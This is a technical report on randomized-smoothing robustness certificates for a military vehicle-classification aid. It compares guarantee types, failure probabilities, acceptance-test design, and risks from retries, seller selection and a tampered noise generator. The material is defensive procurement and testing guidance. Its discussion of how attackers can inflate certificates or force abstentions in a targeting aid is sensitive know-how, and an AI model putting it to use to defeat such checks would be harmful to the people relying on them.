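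An image with a false certificate in this table may still meet the contract's requirement. If CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.70 and the label holds only up to 0.69, the certificate is false, but the image still meets the required radius of 0.5.

### Guarantees that hold on average over images

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, meaning the limit of α applies to each image separately. Some faster methods offer a marginal guarantee, which limits only the average error rate over many images, so the error rate on a particular image or kind of vehicle can be much higher.

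The quick check that Zargarbashi and colleagues propose, which they call a proxy certificate, has a marginal guarantee. The proxy runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the network's score for the label is above a threshold. The designers choose the threshold in advance:

1. They collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will meet, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
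2. They treat any approval of an image that failed the full certificate as a possible false approval.
3. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps possible false approvals below a target rate.

The target must be lower than the advertised error rate because an opponent can alter an image to make approval more likely. The correction uses the same formula as the worst-case vote share. For an advertised rate of 5%, a noise level of 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, at most 12 possible false approvals may pass the threshold.

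At a radius of 0.75, the target falls to about 0.08%. The procedure always counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 images the estimated rate can't go below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. So no threshold can meet the target, which is consistent with the missing entries for that radius in the published results.

Zargarbashi and colleagues call the advertised error rate α and set it at 0.05. CERTIFY's α is a different quantity, and they set a separate failure probability of 0.001 for their full certificates. The table shows the results on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

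| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | Pointwise | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | Marginal | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if the proxy rejects | Marginal | 72.35% | 829 |

The proxy alone still needs 51 runs because 50 of them choose the label.

The combined method approves 72.35% of images and the full certificate approves 70.06%. The difference of 2.29 percentage points equals the combined method's measured rate of false approvals, so the extra approvals do not show greater robustness. A buyer who ranked the two methods by approvals would reward the combined method for its errors.

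The 5% limit is a share of all images, not just of those the proxy approves. If the proxy approves 56% of images and false approvals reach the limit, about 9% of approvals are false. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved only 29% of images, so the limit would allow up to 17% of approvals to be false. The measured rates were lower, at about 4% and 1%.

The limit is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. In one experiment, with a vision transformer at a radius of zero, the measured rate was 5.79%. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that a single calibration set can exceed the limit slightly and that larger sets reduce the variation. A seller could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still deliver a proxy with an error rate above 5%.

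A limit on the average error rate protects small groups least. If a fifth of the vehicles are civilian, a 5% overall limit would still be met if a quarter of the civilian images were falsely approved and no others were. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the limit in rare classes. The seller could reduce this risk by finding a threshold for each class and using the strictest one for all images. That would require at least 36 labelled calibration images per class for a radius of 0.14 and about 245 for a radius of 0.5.

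In a war, the opponent partly decides which vehicles the aid sees, so it can also undermine the average by sending more of the type on which the proxy does badly. The guarantee covers alterations to images within the radius, but it assumes that the original images come from the same source as the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest their method for settings that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the certificate that takes more computation.

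Some certifiers use no random sampling, so they have no failure probability α. The best certified accuracy that Zargarbashi and colleagues list for such a certifier on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 is 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for smoothing and 48.5% for the proxy alone. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a buyer who requires a certificate with no failure probability appears to get fewer certified images than one who accepts a small α.

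### A certificate without noise samples

*RRISE* removes noise sampling from the deployed system. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a single pass over the original image how the classifier would label noisy copies of it. The surrogate sometimes predicts too high a share for the top label, so a calibration step measures how far its predictions exceed lower bounds obtained by running the classifier on noisy copies. The method then subtracts a fixed safety margin from every prediction before calculating a radius.

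The guarantee has two error allowances, one for the noise samples used in calibration and one for images on which the margin is too small. In the main comparison these are 0.1% and 24.9%, so the total failure level is 25%. Ordinary smoothing was also run with α = 0.25 to match. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, certified accuracy at a radius of zero was 33.9% for the surrogate and 34.8% for ordinary smoothing.

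Both methods have a 75% confidence level, but they fail differently. CERTIFY draws new noise on each run, so a false certificate will probably not reappear on the next. The surrogate uses no noise after calibration. If it overestimates an image's vote share by more than the margin, it gives that image the same inflated radius every time, and an opponent who finds the image can keep using it.

The failure rate can also be higher among certificates than over all images. If the surrogate gives a positive radius to 90% of images, a 25% failure rate over all images would allow up to 28% of those radii to be unsound.

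The guarantee also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, and an image that an attacker has altered breaks that assumption. Under the certificate for the original image, g keeps its label when the image changes slightly, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. The calibration step does not show that the surrogate would give g's label on the altered image.

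A stricter confidence level also requires a much larger safety margin with the surrogate. On CIFAR-100, the margin rises from 0.16 at a failure level of 25% to 0.57 at 5% and 0.76 at 1%. A predicted share can't exceed 1, so at 5% the adjusted share is at most 0.43. No image can get a certificate at that level, because the adjusted share is below one half. The paper's table still lists 33.9% certified accuracy at every level, which contradicts the paper's own definition, so a buyer should not rely on those figures for the stricter levels.

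With CERTIFY, lowering α from 25% to 1% reduces the radius only slightly, from about 0.51 to 0.50 for an image with a 98% vote among 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25.

### Five meanings of 95%

A bid could quote 95% for any of the guarantees described above. The table shows what the remaining 5% would allow in each case.

| Guarantee | Source of chance | What the 5% allows |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY with α = 0.05 | Noise for one image | Up to a 5% chance of a false certificate on each run, for any image |
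| Theorem 6 with ρ = 0.05 | Noise across the whole test | Up to one test in 20 overstates the score for its own images |
| 95% bound for all images of this kind | Choice of images, and noise | Up to one test in 20 overstates the aid's certified accuracy |
| Proxy with a 5% error rate | Calibration set, new image and noise | An average of up to 5% of all images get a false approval, possibly most of them civilian |
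| Surrogate with a 5% failure level | Calibration set and new image | An average of up to 5% of all images have an overestimated vote share, and the error repeats on the same image |

A higher percentage does not turn an average error rate into a limit that holds for each image. A proxy with a 0.1% error rate could still make all its errors on one rare type of vehicle, while CERTIFY at α = 0.05 would have at most a 5% chance of issuing a wrong certificate for any given image of that type.

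## Choosing an acceptable failure probability

The value α = 0.001 is a research convention. Cohen and colleagues used it in all their experiments unless they stated otherwise, and loosened it to 0.01 when they attacked their own classifier. Six years later, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 0.001 again in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. Neither paper connects the number with the harm a wrong label could do.

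A buyer chooses two failure probabilities, one for CERTIFY in the acceptance test and one for PREDICT in the field. A very low value barely changes the test results, because the test uses 100,000 noisy copies per image, but it makes the aid abstain much more often in the field, where it may use only 100.

### The price in the acceptance test

The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which it returns only when all n copies get the same label. The table gives this maximum for three values of α.

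| Noisy copies (n) | α = one in a thousand | α = one in a million | α = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ | 0.89σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.21σ | 2.04σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ | 2.87σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ | 3.53σ |

Tightening α from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest certifiable radius by 7% with 100,000 copies and by 41% with 100. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound on the label's share is roughly ln(1/α)/n below 100%, and this change in α triples ln(1/α). The gap therefore grows from 0.007% to 0.021% with 100,000 copies, which hardly matters, and from 6.7% to 18.7% with 100.

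The tester can recover the lost radius by tripling the number of copies. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, that would lengthen a 500-image test from about 15 hours to 46.

Most buyers won't need to, because a stricter α barely reduces the certified radius of images near the required radius. At σ = 0.25, the threshold for a radius of 0.5 rises from about 97,870 votes out of 100,000 to 97,947 when α is one in a million and 98,003 when α is one in a billion. Only images with counts between the old and new thresholds change from a pass to a fail. The worked image, with 98,000 votes, would miss the strictest threshold by three. Cohen and colleagues varied α for their ImageNet classifier and also found that certified accuracy was "not very sensitive" to it.

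An α of one in a million is sensible for the acceptance test. The chance of any false certificate among 500 images is then at most one in 2,000, compared with at most one half at α = 0.001.

### The price in the field

PREDICT needs a more lopsided vote to answer when α is smaller. The table shows the votes needed when only two labels receive any. It also gives the answering radius, the largest change at which the aid still answers 99% of the time, for an image with a certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25.

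| α | Votes needed out of 100 | Answering radius | Votes needed out of 1,000 | Answering radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 67 | 0.32 | 553 | 0.44 |
| One in a million | 75 | 0.26 | 578 | 0.43 |
| One in a billion | 81 | 0.20 | 597 | 0.42 |

With 100 noisy copies, an image with a true split of 75–25 gets an answer about 97% of the time if the allowed failure probability is one in a thousand, but about 10% of the time if it is one in a billion. The reviewers would have to handle the additional abstentions. The stricter limit would also make it easier for an opponent to force abstentions, because it shrinks the answering radius by more than a third.

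More copies solve this problem too. With 300 copies and α at one in a billion, the aid needs 203 votes and the answering radius is about 0.34, slightly larger than with 100 copies and α at one in a thousand. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used, the aid would take 0.45 seconds per image instead of 0.15. If a contract lowers α in the field without fixing the number of copies, the seller can keep that number low and let the aid abstain more often.

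### How few copies are enough

A seller who wants to use few noisy copies may cite Seferis and colleagues, who report in their abstract that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice "with minimal loss". They smoothed LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, to keep it refusing harmful requests when an attacker alters the attached image. A second model judged each reply harmful or harmless, so each noisy copy counted as a vote for one of two labels.

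At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the average radius with 100 copies was about 60% of that with 1,000 copies and about half of that with 10,000. Certified accuracy, averaged over all radii, fell less, by around 10% compared with 1,000 copies and 15% compared with 10,000. The size of the loss depends on the required radius. In the vehicle contract the loss would be total, because 100 copies can never certify a radius of 0.5.

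Seferis and colleagues also derive a formula that links α, the number of copies and the radius. The average radius, as a share of what infinitely many copies would give, is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2).

With 100,000 copies, the formula gives a loss of 1.7% at a failure probability of one in a thousand and 3.2% at one in a billion. With 1,000 copies, the losses are 17% and 32%. With 100 copies at one in a billion, it gives a loss of 100%, which is wrong because a unanimous vote would still earn 0.89σ. The derivation assumes many copies and images whose top label mostly gets more than 70% of the votes. In the experiments, measured radii were larger than the formula predicted when there were few copies. The formula is good enough for planning an acceptance test, but a seller shouldn't use it to predict the fielded aid's behavior.

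The timings are more useful for the field. On four data-centre graphics cards, certification took about 1.6 seconds for any number of copies up to 50, because the hardware processed them in parallel. It took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000. A buyer can ask how many copies the aid's own hardware can process at once, since using fewer copies saves almost no time.

### Working back from a mission

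If the aid runs on video and makes ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. At α = 0.001, PREDICT's guarantee then allows up to 36 labels an hour, on average, that differ from the smoothed classifier's own, compared with 0.6 at the 600 images an hour assumed so far.

A buyer can run the same calculation backwards to get a value of α:

1. Count the decisions in a mission. Four hours at ten a second is 144,000.
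2. Choose an acceptable chance that noise causes even one wrong return during the mission, such as 1%.
3. Divide the second number by the first. The result is about 7 in 100 million.

With 100 copies, the aid would then need 77 votes to answer instead of 67.

Before paying for a smaller α, the buyer should compare the errors that α limits with the network's own mistakes, which it does not cover. Aid A from the two bids mislabelled 10 of 500 test images, or 2%. At 36,000 decisions an hour, the same rate would produce 720 wrong labels, twenty times the most that noise could add at α = 0.001. At this rate, a better network would prevent far more errors than a smaller α.

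### Why the usual rate is far below the limit

In their proof, Cohen and colleagues write the chance of a wrong return as the chance that a wrong label gets the most votes, multiplied by the chance that PREDICT answers when that has happened. The second chance is at most α. They replace the first with 1 to get a limit of α that holds for every image.

For most images, the first chance is tiny. Even when two labels are almost tied, it is only about one half, which lowers the limit from 36 wrong returns an hour to 18. With three labels almost tied, it is about two thirds, and the limit is 24 an hour. The table shows the results when every frame has the same true split between two labels and the aid uses 100 copies at α = 0.001.

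| True split | Wrong returns at 36,000 decisions an hour |
|---|---|
| Almost exactly 50–50 | 16 an hour |
| 52–48 | 3.5 an hour |
| 55–45 | One in about 4 hours |
| 60–40 | One in about 26 days |

The first row is below 18 because vote counts are whole numbers, so the 67-vote threshold is slightly stricter than α requires. The ImageNet results, in which the rate of wrong returns rounded to zero, fit the table but are weak evidence for it, because a rate of 0.4%, four times α, would also round to zero.

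An opponent may try to keep the vote near 50–50, as in the attack that Cohen and colleagues describe for forcing abstentions. A crew would notice that the aid had almost stopped answering, but might still trust one of its roughly 31 answers an hour, half of which would be wrong.

An opponent who can bring the vote to a tie can often push it slightly past the tie. This changes the smoothed classifier's own label, and α doesn't limit how often the aid returns the new label. The worst case for α therefore applies only to a narrow range of attacks, and 36 an hour is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

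### Successive video frames

Successive frames show almost the same picture, so the aid's decisions on them are not independent. The limit of 36 expected errors an hour still holds, because expected errors add up whether or not they are independent. But the errors will cluster on the few vehicles whose votes are close.

A vehicle that stays in view for a minute requires 600 decisions, one per frame. If the vote on its label is almost tied throughout, the chance of at least one wrong label is about 23%, although the chance on each frame is only 0.04%. If a single "hostile" label is enough to put a vehicle on the target list, the buyer should set an acceptable failure probability per vehicle and divide it by the number of frames in which a vehicle is likely to appear.

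The aid could instead require the same label on two successive frames. If it draws fresh noise for each frame, the chance that both returns are wrong is at most α², or one in a million at α = 0.001. That reduces the limit from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours, but adds a tenth of a second's delay and some extra abstentions. The benefit largely disappears if the seller reuses one set of noise samples, because nearly identical pictures with the same noise get nearly the same votes. A second frame also doesn't help when the network misclassifies the vehicle, since it will probably misclassify it in both frames.

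### Hazard levels in the safety standard

A program office is likely to look for an acceptable value of α in the US military's system safety standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended edition dated 27 September 2023 as current. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E. Slides from 2024 on the site of NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a plan to ask civilian standards bodies whether they could write a replacement or adapt an existing standard. A contract should therefore cite the edition by date.

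An appendix to the 2012 text gives example probability levels, which the standard combines with a mishap's severity to rate the risk. The last column is for catastrophic mishaps, the most severe category.

| Level | Example probability | Risk if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 10 | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
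| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium |

If someone looked up α in this table, exactly 0.001 would count as "occasional" and 0.0009 as "remote". The rating would drop from high to serious even though the aid had barely changed.

Comparing α directly with a hazard level is unsound because hazard levels measure how often mishaps occur over a stated exposure, such as the life of one item, a number of missile firings or a number of flight hours. α bounds the probability of a wrong return from a single run of PREDICT or a false certificate from a single run of CERTIFY. To convert α to a hazard level, an analyst needs the number of decisions in the exposure and the share of wrong returns that end in a mishap.

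For example, an aid with α at one in a million that makes 36,000 decisions an hour over a service life of 1,000 hours could return up to 36 wrong labels because of noise. If one in 10,000 of these led to a mistaken attack, the expected number of mistaken attacks would be 0.0036 per service life, which is "occasional". The expected number per hour would be 3.6 in a million, which is "remote". The analyst would also have to add mishaps caused by the network's own errors, which would probably be more numerous.

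For software, the standard's first step combines the severity of a possible mishap with the amount of control the software has, without using probability, to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. The appendix on software gives example criteria for rating a defect by the safeguards that remain. If only one independent interlock or human action stands between the defect and a catastrophic mishap, the risk is serious. With two it is medium, and with three it is low. By these criteria, adding an interlock to the firing circuit improves the rating, but reducing α from one in a million to one in a billion does not.

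### The confidence customary in defence testing

US defence testers often plan for 80% confidence, and sometimes 90%. At 80%, they accept a 20% chance of passing a system that misses the requirement, which is called the buyer's risk. This risk depends on which trials or images happened to be in the test. Testers accept a fairly large risk because every extra trial costs money.

A drafter who applied the 80% to the certificates would set α at 0.2. Up to 14 of the 70 vehicle images that failed in the running example could then be expected to pass falsely. The seller would gain almost nothing. For example, the radius for the worked image would rise only from 0.506 to about 0.51.

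The opposite mistake would be to demand 99.9% confidence in the overall test result because the certificates have it. For the same margin of error, 99.9% confidence takes about 13 times as many images as 80%. Reducing α a million-fold takes only three or four times as many noisy copies, which the tester can generate by computer. A buyer can therefore reasonably combine 80% or 90% confidence in the overall result with an α of one in a million for each certificate, but the contract needs to state the two numbers separately.

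### Certificates with no failure probability

A buyer can avoid choosing α by using a method that counts every possible vote instead of sampling. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives such a method for an opponent who can change one square patch of the image in any way, for example with a sticker.

The most successful version blanks out all but one vertical band of the image instead of adding Gaussian noise. The base classifier votes for a label based on that band, and repeats this with the band in every possible position. If the band is s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches the band in only m + s − 1 positions. At worst, the attacker moves each of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(m + s − 1), so a label with a larger lead than that is certain to remain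 the winner.

In an image 224 pixels wide, with bands of 25 pixels, a patch 20 pixels wide can affect 44 of the 224 votes. If a vehicle gets 160 votes for "hostile" and 60 for "civilian", the patch can reduce the lead of 100 by at most 88, so the label holds. This takes 224 runs of the network, fewer than the 1,000 noisy copies a careful buyer might want in the field.

The certificate has no α because the count is exact. The seller and the tester should get the same result from the same image every time, so neither can blame a failed test on unlucky noise. The certificate also applies to the aid as fielded. The aid always returns the label with the most votes and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so an opponent limited to one such patch cannot force an abstention on a certified image. The buyer still needs a confidence level because the test images are only a sample, and a certified label may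 still be wrong.

Exact counting works only because there are so few bands. An earlier method for scattered changes showed the base classifier 45 randomly chosen pixels of a 784-pixel image, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values, so nobody can exactly count the votes for the vehicle contract's L2 certificates. The patch certificate does not replace the L2 certificates, because a faint change across the whole image touches every band. Two stickers in different places could affect twice as many votes, so the vehicle would need a lead of more than 176. The guarantee does not cover netting or a new coat of paint.

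Accuracy is the other limit. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against a 5 × 5 pixel patch, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against a 42 × 42 patch, with 44.6% accuracy on unaltered images. They note that later work tightened the certificate, so a seller today may do better. A buyer mainly worried about stickers could ask bidders for a patch certificate as well as an L2 certificate, and set α only for the L2 one.

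## Running the acceptance test so that the confidence level holds

A confidence level holds only if the tester follows the procedure that the calculation is based on. If they rerun a failed image, change a setting halfway through or draw noise from a faulty generator, the report may still give 99.9%, but the true figure will be lower.

In US practice, this test is part of developmental testing, which checks whether a system complies with its contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Operational testing, in which representative crews use the system for its mission, is separate.

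### The procedure in order

1. The seller delivers the final network weights and the code that prepares each image. Both parties record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. Both parties sign a list of settings: σ, n₀, n, α and the required radius for CERTIFY, and the number of copies and α for the fielded aid.
3. The buyer draws the test images at random from a collection that the seller has never seen.
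4. The buyer fixes the seed of the random-number generator and runs CERTIFY once on each image. The tester then runs PREDICT once on each image with the field settings.
5. The software logs the seed and the number of votes for every label, in the first batch as well as the second.
6. The tester applies the agreed counting rule and compares the score with the pass mark.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the freeze by noting that AI systems usually change configuration quickly, which makes it hard to generalise from any particular test. If the aid will run in a compressed form on the vehicle's computer, the parties should freeze that form, because compression can change the network's labels.

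The contract also has to specify an independent test dataset. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, distinguishes "test datasets", which developers and testers share, from "independent test datasets", which developers never see and which have no images in common with the other datasets. A clause that mentions only a "test dataset" could therefore entitle the seller to the images. Under the manual, the independent set should also include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The buyer should set the proportion of these before the images are drawn, because the score will apply only to that mix.

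Either side can recompute every radius from the log without running the network again. If they dispute the counts, they can replay the run from the logged seed. The generator will produce the same noise, so the counts should match, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Because a replay draws no new noise, it does not count as a second attempt. A different seed does draw new noise, so nobody should be able to try several seeds on the test images and keep the most favourable. If the computer crashes partway through, the tester should keep the results for the finished images and resume with the next one.

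### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the contract requires a certified accuracy of at least 80%. With a pass mark of 400 out of 500, an aid just short of the requirement would pass about half the time, and one with a true certified accuracy of 78% would pass about 15% of the time. To be 90% confident that an aid that passes meets the requirement, the buyer needs a higher pass mark.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets out the calculation. Let m be the number of images, p the share of all images that the aid would miss, and c the largest number of misses the buyer will accept. If the images are independent, the chance that the aid passes is

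Σ (from d = 0 to c) of [ m! / (d!(m − d)!) ] × p^d × (1 − p)^(m − d).

The buyer's risk is this chance when p is just above the allowed 20%. The seller's risk is one minus this chance when p is comfortably below 20%, for example 15%. The parties choose both risks, and a computer searches for values of m and c that meet both. Kiermeier, writing on acceptance sampling, notes that standards often use a seller's risk of 5%.

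For 500 images and a buyer's risk of at most 10%, the test allows at most c = 88 failures, so at least 412 images must pass. The table gives exact results for four test sizes.

| Images | Pass mark | Buyer's risk at a true 80% | Seller's risk at a true 83% | Seller's risk at a true 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 168 | 9.0% | 60% | 30% |
| 500 | 412 | 9.8% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 817 | 9.5% | 13% | 0.2% |
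| 2,000 | 1,624 | 9.4% | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |

The pass mark holds the buyer's risk near 10% in every row of the table, so more images mainly protect the seller. An aid that truly reaches 85% fails the 500-image test about one time in twenty, but fails a 200-image test nearly one time in three. A bidder should read the pass mark as well as the requirement, because an aid built to reach exactly 80% will fail nine times in ten.

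A smaller margin requires many more images. The test would need about 1,400 to keep the seller's risk at 5% for an aid at 83% instead of 85%. A buyer who accepts the 80% confidence customary in defence testing could lower the pass mark on 500 images from 412 to 409.

These risks come from the choice of images. At α = 0.001, false certificates could add only about 0.2 percentage points to the buyer's risk.

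### How retries use up the confidence

CERTIFY's α covers one run on one image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes a tester who finds that 100,000 copies were not enough and wants to draw more. The first test has already used up the allowed failure probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover another. As with repeated votes in the field, each further run adds another chance of error. At α = 0.001, the probability of wrongly certifying an image at least once in a thousand runs can reach 63%.

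A seller may still have a fair reason to ask for a retry. An image with a true vote share of 97.8% should get a certificate at the required radius of 0.5, but it will get one in only about 7% of runs. With ten tries, its chance is about one half. The tester can't tell this image from one that falls just short, so the contract shouldn't allow open-ended retries. It can fix the number of tries and require α to be divided by that number or, better, require more copies from the start. In a single run of a million copies, this image would pass about 97% of the time.

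Retrying the whole test is worse for the buyer, whose risk is much larger than α. If an aid just below 80% has a 10% chance of passing, it has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of passing at least once in three tries on fresh image sets. The calculation is the same if the seller changes the aid between tries without improving it.

A buyer who wants to allow three tries can raise the pass mark to 417 out of 500. The total buyer's risk is then about 9%. An aid that truly reaches 85% would fail each try about 14% of the time, but all three only 0.3% of the time. This is good for both sides, provided the buyer has 1,500 unseen images ready. Reusing the first 500 would not give an independent try, and if the seller has learned which images failed, training on them could raise the score without making the aid better on other images.

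### Several systems in one row of results

The results table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists, for each radius, the certified accuracy at the noise level that works best for that radius. The figures correctly show what the method can do, but no single classifier achieves all of them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports results for one ImageNet classifier with the same kind of noise training, at σ = 1 throughout.

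| Required radius | Best σ for each radius (Cohen and colleagues) | One classifier at σ = 1 (Horváth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 12% |

The 49% comes from a classifier at σ = 0.25, which cannot certify any image at a radius of 1. A buyer who read the middle column as describing one product would expect 11 points more at the smallest radius than the σ = 1 classifier achieves. The 19% at a radius of 2 almost certainly comes from σ = 1 as well. The original table lists σ = 0.5 for it, but 100,000 unanimous votes at that noise level certify a radius of only about 1.9.

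The acceptance test also becomes less reliable if the seller submits several versions and keeps the best score. If five versions all fall just short of 80%, the chance that at least one passes by luck is higher than it would be for a single version. It is lower than the 41% that five independent tests would give, because the versions face the same images and tend to fail on the same ones, but nobody can calculate it in advance. The seller should choose σ on its own images before the freeze. If the buyer agrees to test five versions, it can set each version's pass mark for a buyer's risk of 2%.

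### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Using a fixed 100,000 copies is wasteful for most images. If the first 1,000 votes all go to "hostile", the radius is clearly above 0.5, and if they split evenly, it isn't. But a tester who checks the ordinary bound after every batch and stops at the first success is in effect repeating the test until it passes.

Horváth and colleagues solve this with planned stages. Their procedure tests a required radius, fixed beforehand, on 100 fresh copies, then 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000. After each stage it issues the certificate, stops because success has become very unlikely, or continues. If the last stage settles nothing, it abstains. Each of the four stages is allowed a failure probability of α/4 (the Bonferroni correction), which keeps the total within α. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to make up for the stricter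 limit.

For one classifier on CIFAR-10's small photographs, at σ = 0.25, this cut the average number of copies about 20-fold at a radius of 0.25 and 6-fold at 0.75. The reduction is smaller at large radii because certifying them requires a very high vote share, which a small batch can't establish. In the vehicle contract, the 100-copy stage could reject an image but not certify one.

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence. This gives a new interval after every vote, with a 1 − α chance that all of the intervals contain the true vote share, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has that chance only at one planned moment. With a confidence sequence, the tester can look or stop at any time, and can continue after an inconclusive result.

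Voráček builds these sequences in two ways. One is a more careful version of the Bonferroni correction. It recalculates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives the kth calculation a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities, α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, add up to no more than α however long the test runs.

The other construction uses an imaginary betting game:

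1. Take a candidate for the true share of "hostile" votes, such as 97.725%, the share needed for a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25. Call it p.
2. Start with one unit of money. Before each vote, stake part of it on "hostile" and the rest on any other result. A winning stake on "hostile" pays 1/p times the amount, and one on the alternative pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true share, the game is fair.
3. Stake the fraction (H + 0.5)/(t + 1) on "hostile", where H is the number of hostile votes among the t copies so far.
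4. If the money ever reaches 1/α units, reject the candidate.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. This is Ville's inequality, and it makes checking after every vote safe. When the candidate is wrong, the running estimate in step 3 makes the bets more favorable, so the money tends to grow. The stakes don't depend on p, so one series of bets tests every candidate at once, and the candidates not yet rejected form the interval.

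At α = 0.001, an image that receives only hostile votes is certified after 459 copies. A tester who had known to plan for exactly that image would have needed only 301, so being able to stop at any time adds about 160 copies. Horváth and colleagues' stages would use 1,100. An image with a true share of 98%, close to the threshold, would take around 70,000 copies on average, so the savings come from the clear cases.

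Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image meets the required radius.

| Network | Required radius | Horváth's stages | Powers-of-two type | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| Original | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
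| Original | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed 17% to 73% fewer copies than the stages across the six comparisons. Retraining the network was enough to cause most of that variation, so a tester shouldn't plan on saving 73%. The figures in the powers-of-two column come from a tuned version that recalculates each time the number of copies grows by 10%.

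The radius of 2 at σ = 1 and the vehicle contract's radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 both equal 2σ. If the vehicle aid behaved like these networks, 500 images would take 20 to 40 minutes instead of 15 hours at the ImageNet speed that Cohen and colleagues measured. The buyer could use the time saved to test more images.

The contract needs a maximum number of copies, such as 200,000, because an image exactly at the threshold may never produce a decision. An image that reaches the limit gets no certificate. The tester also learns less from each image, because the vote stops once the answer for one radius is clear. If the buyer also wants a score at a larger radius, for example to establish an answering radius, the tester can continue the same sequence with the same α.

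Voráček proposes a further refinement that suits a contract less well, a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound. It adds one random number to the calculation and gives slightly larger radii, but unless the vote is unanimous, the gain is smaller than one extra vote would give. Two people with the same counts could get different radii, and the parties would have one more random number to log and argue about.

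### Noise from a tampered generator

Every calculation so far assumes that the noise is Gaussian. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) examines what happens if an attacker controls the random-number generator. In its example, an analyst uses smoothing to look for enemy tanks in satellite images. An attacker could inflate the radius to make a label seem more robust than it is, or shrink it until the analyst overlooks a tank. Shrunken radii could also make a good aid fail its acceptance test, so the seller also has an interest in checking the noise.

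An attack on a common random number generator changed as little as one bit in each 64-bit number. Its effect was measured on 500 CIFAR-10 images, each certified with 10,000 noisy copies. The crudest version made all the noise positive and overstated the worst radius by a factor of 81 compared with the unaltered generator, but a standard test for Gaussian noise detected it easily. The subtlest version passed that test on 5,000 samples. It overstated 7% of radii by more than half, and the worst by a factor of 6.

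The altered generators could pass NIST's suite of tests for random bits at its default settings. Three of the tests caught every attack when the streams were a million bits long. These tests detected the subtle attacks only in streams longer than 100,000 bits, although their recommended minimum is 100 bits. A certificate that the generator "passed the NIST tests" therefore means little unless it gives the length of the streams.

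Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself with several different tests and about 100,000 samples, since no single test detected every attack reliably. A generator that had not been tampered with also failed one of the tests at that sample size, so the parties should agree beforehand that a single failure leads to an investigation, not automatic rejection. The 500-image test with 100,000 copies of each image uses about 7.5 trillion random numbers if the images are 224 × 224 pixels in colour. The tester should take the samples from the run itself, at unpredictable moments, because a generator could produce correct noise in a separate trial but not in the run.

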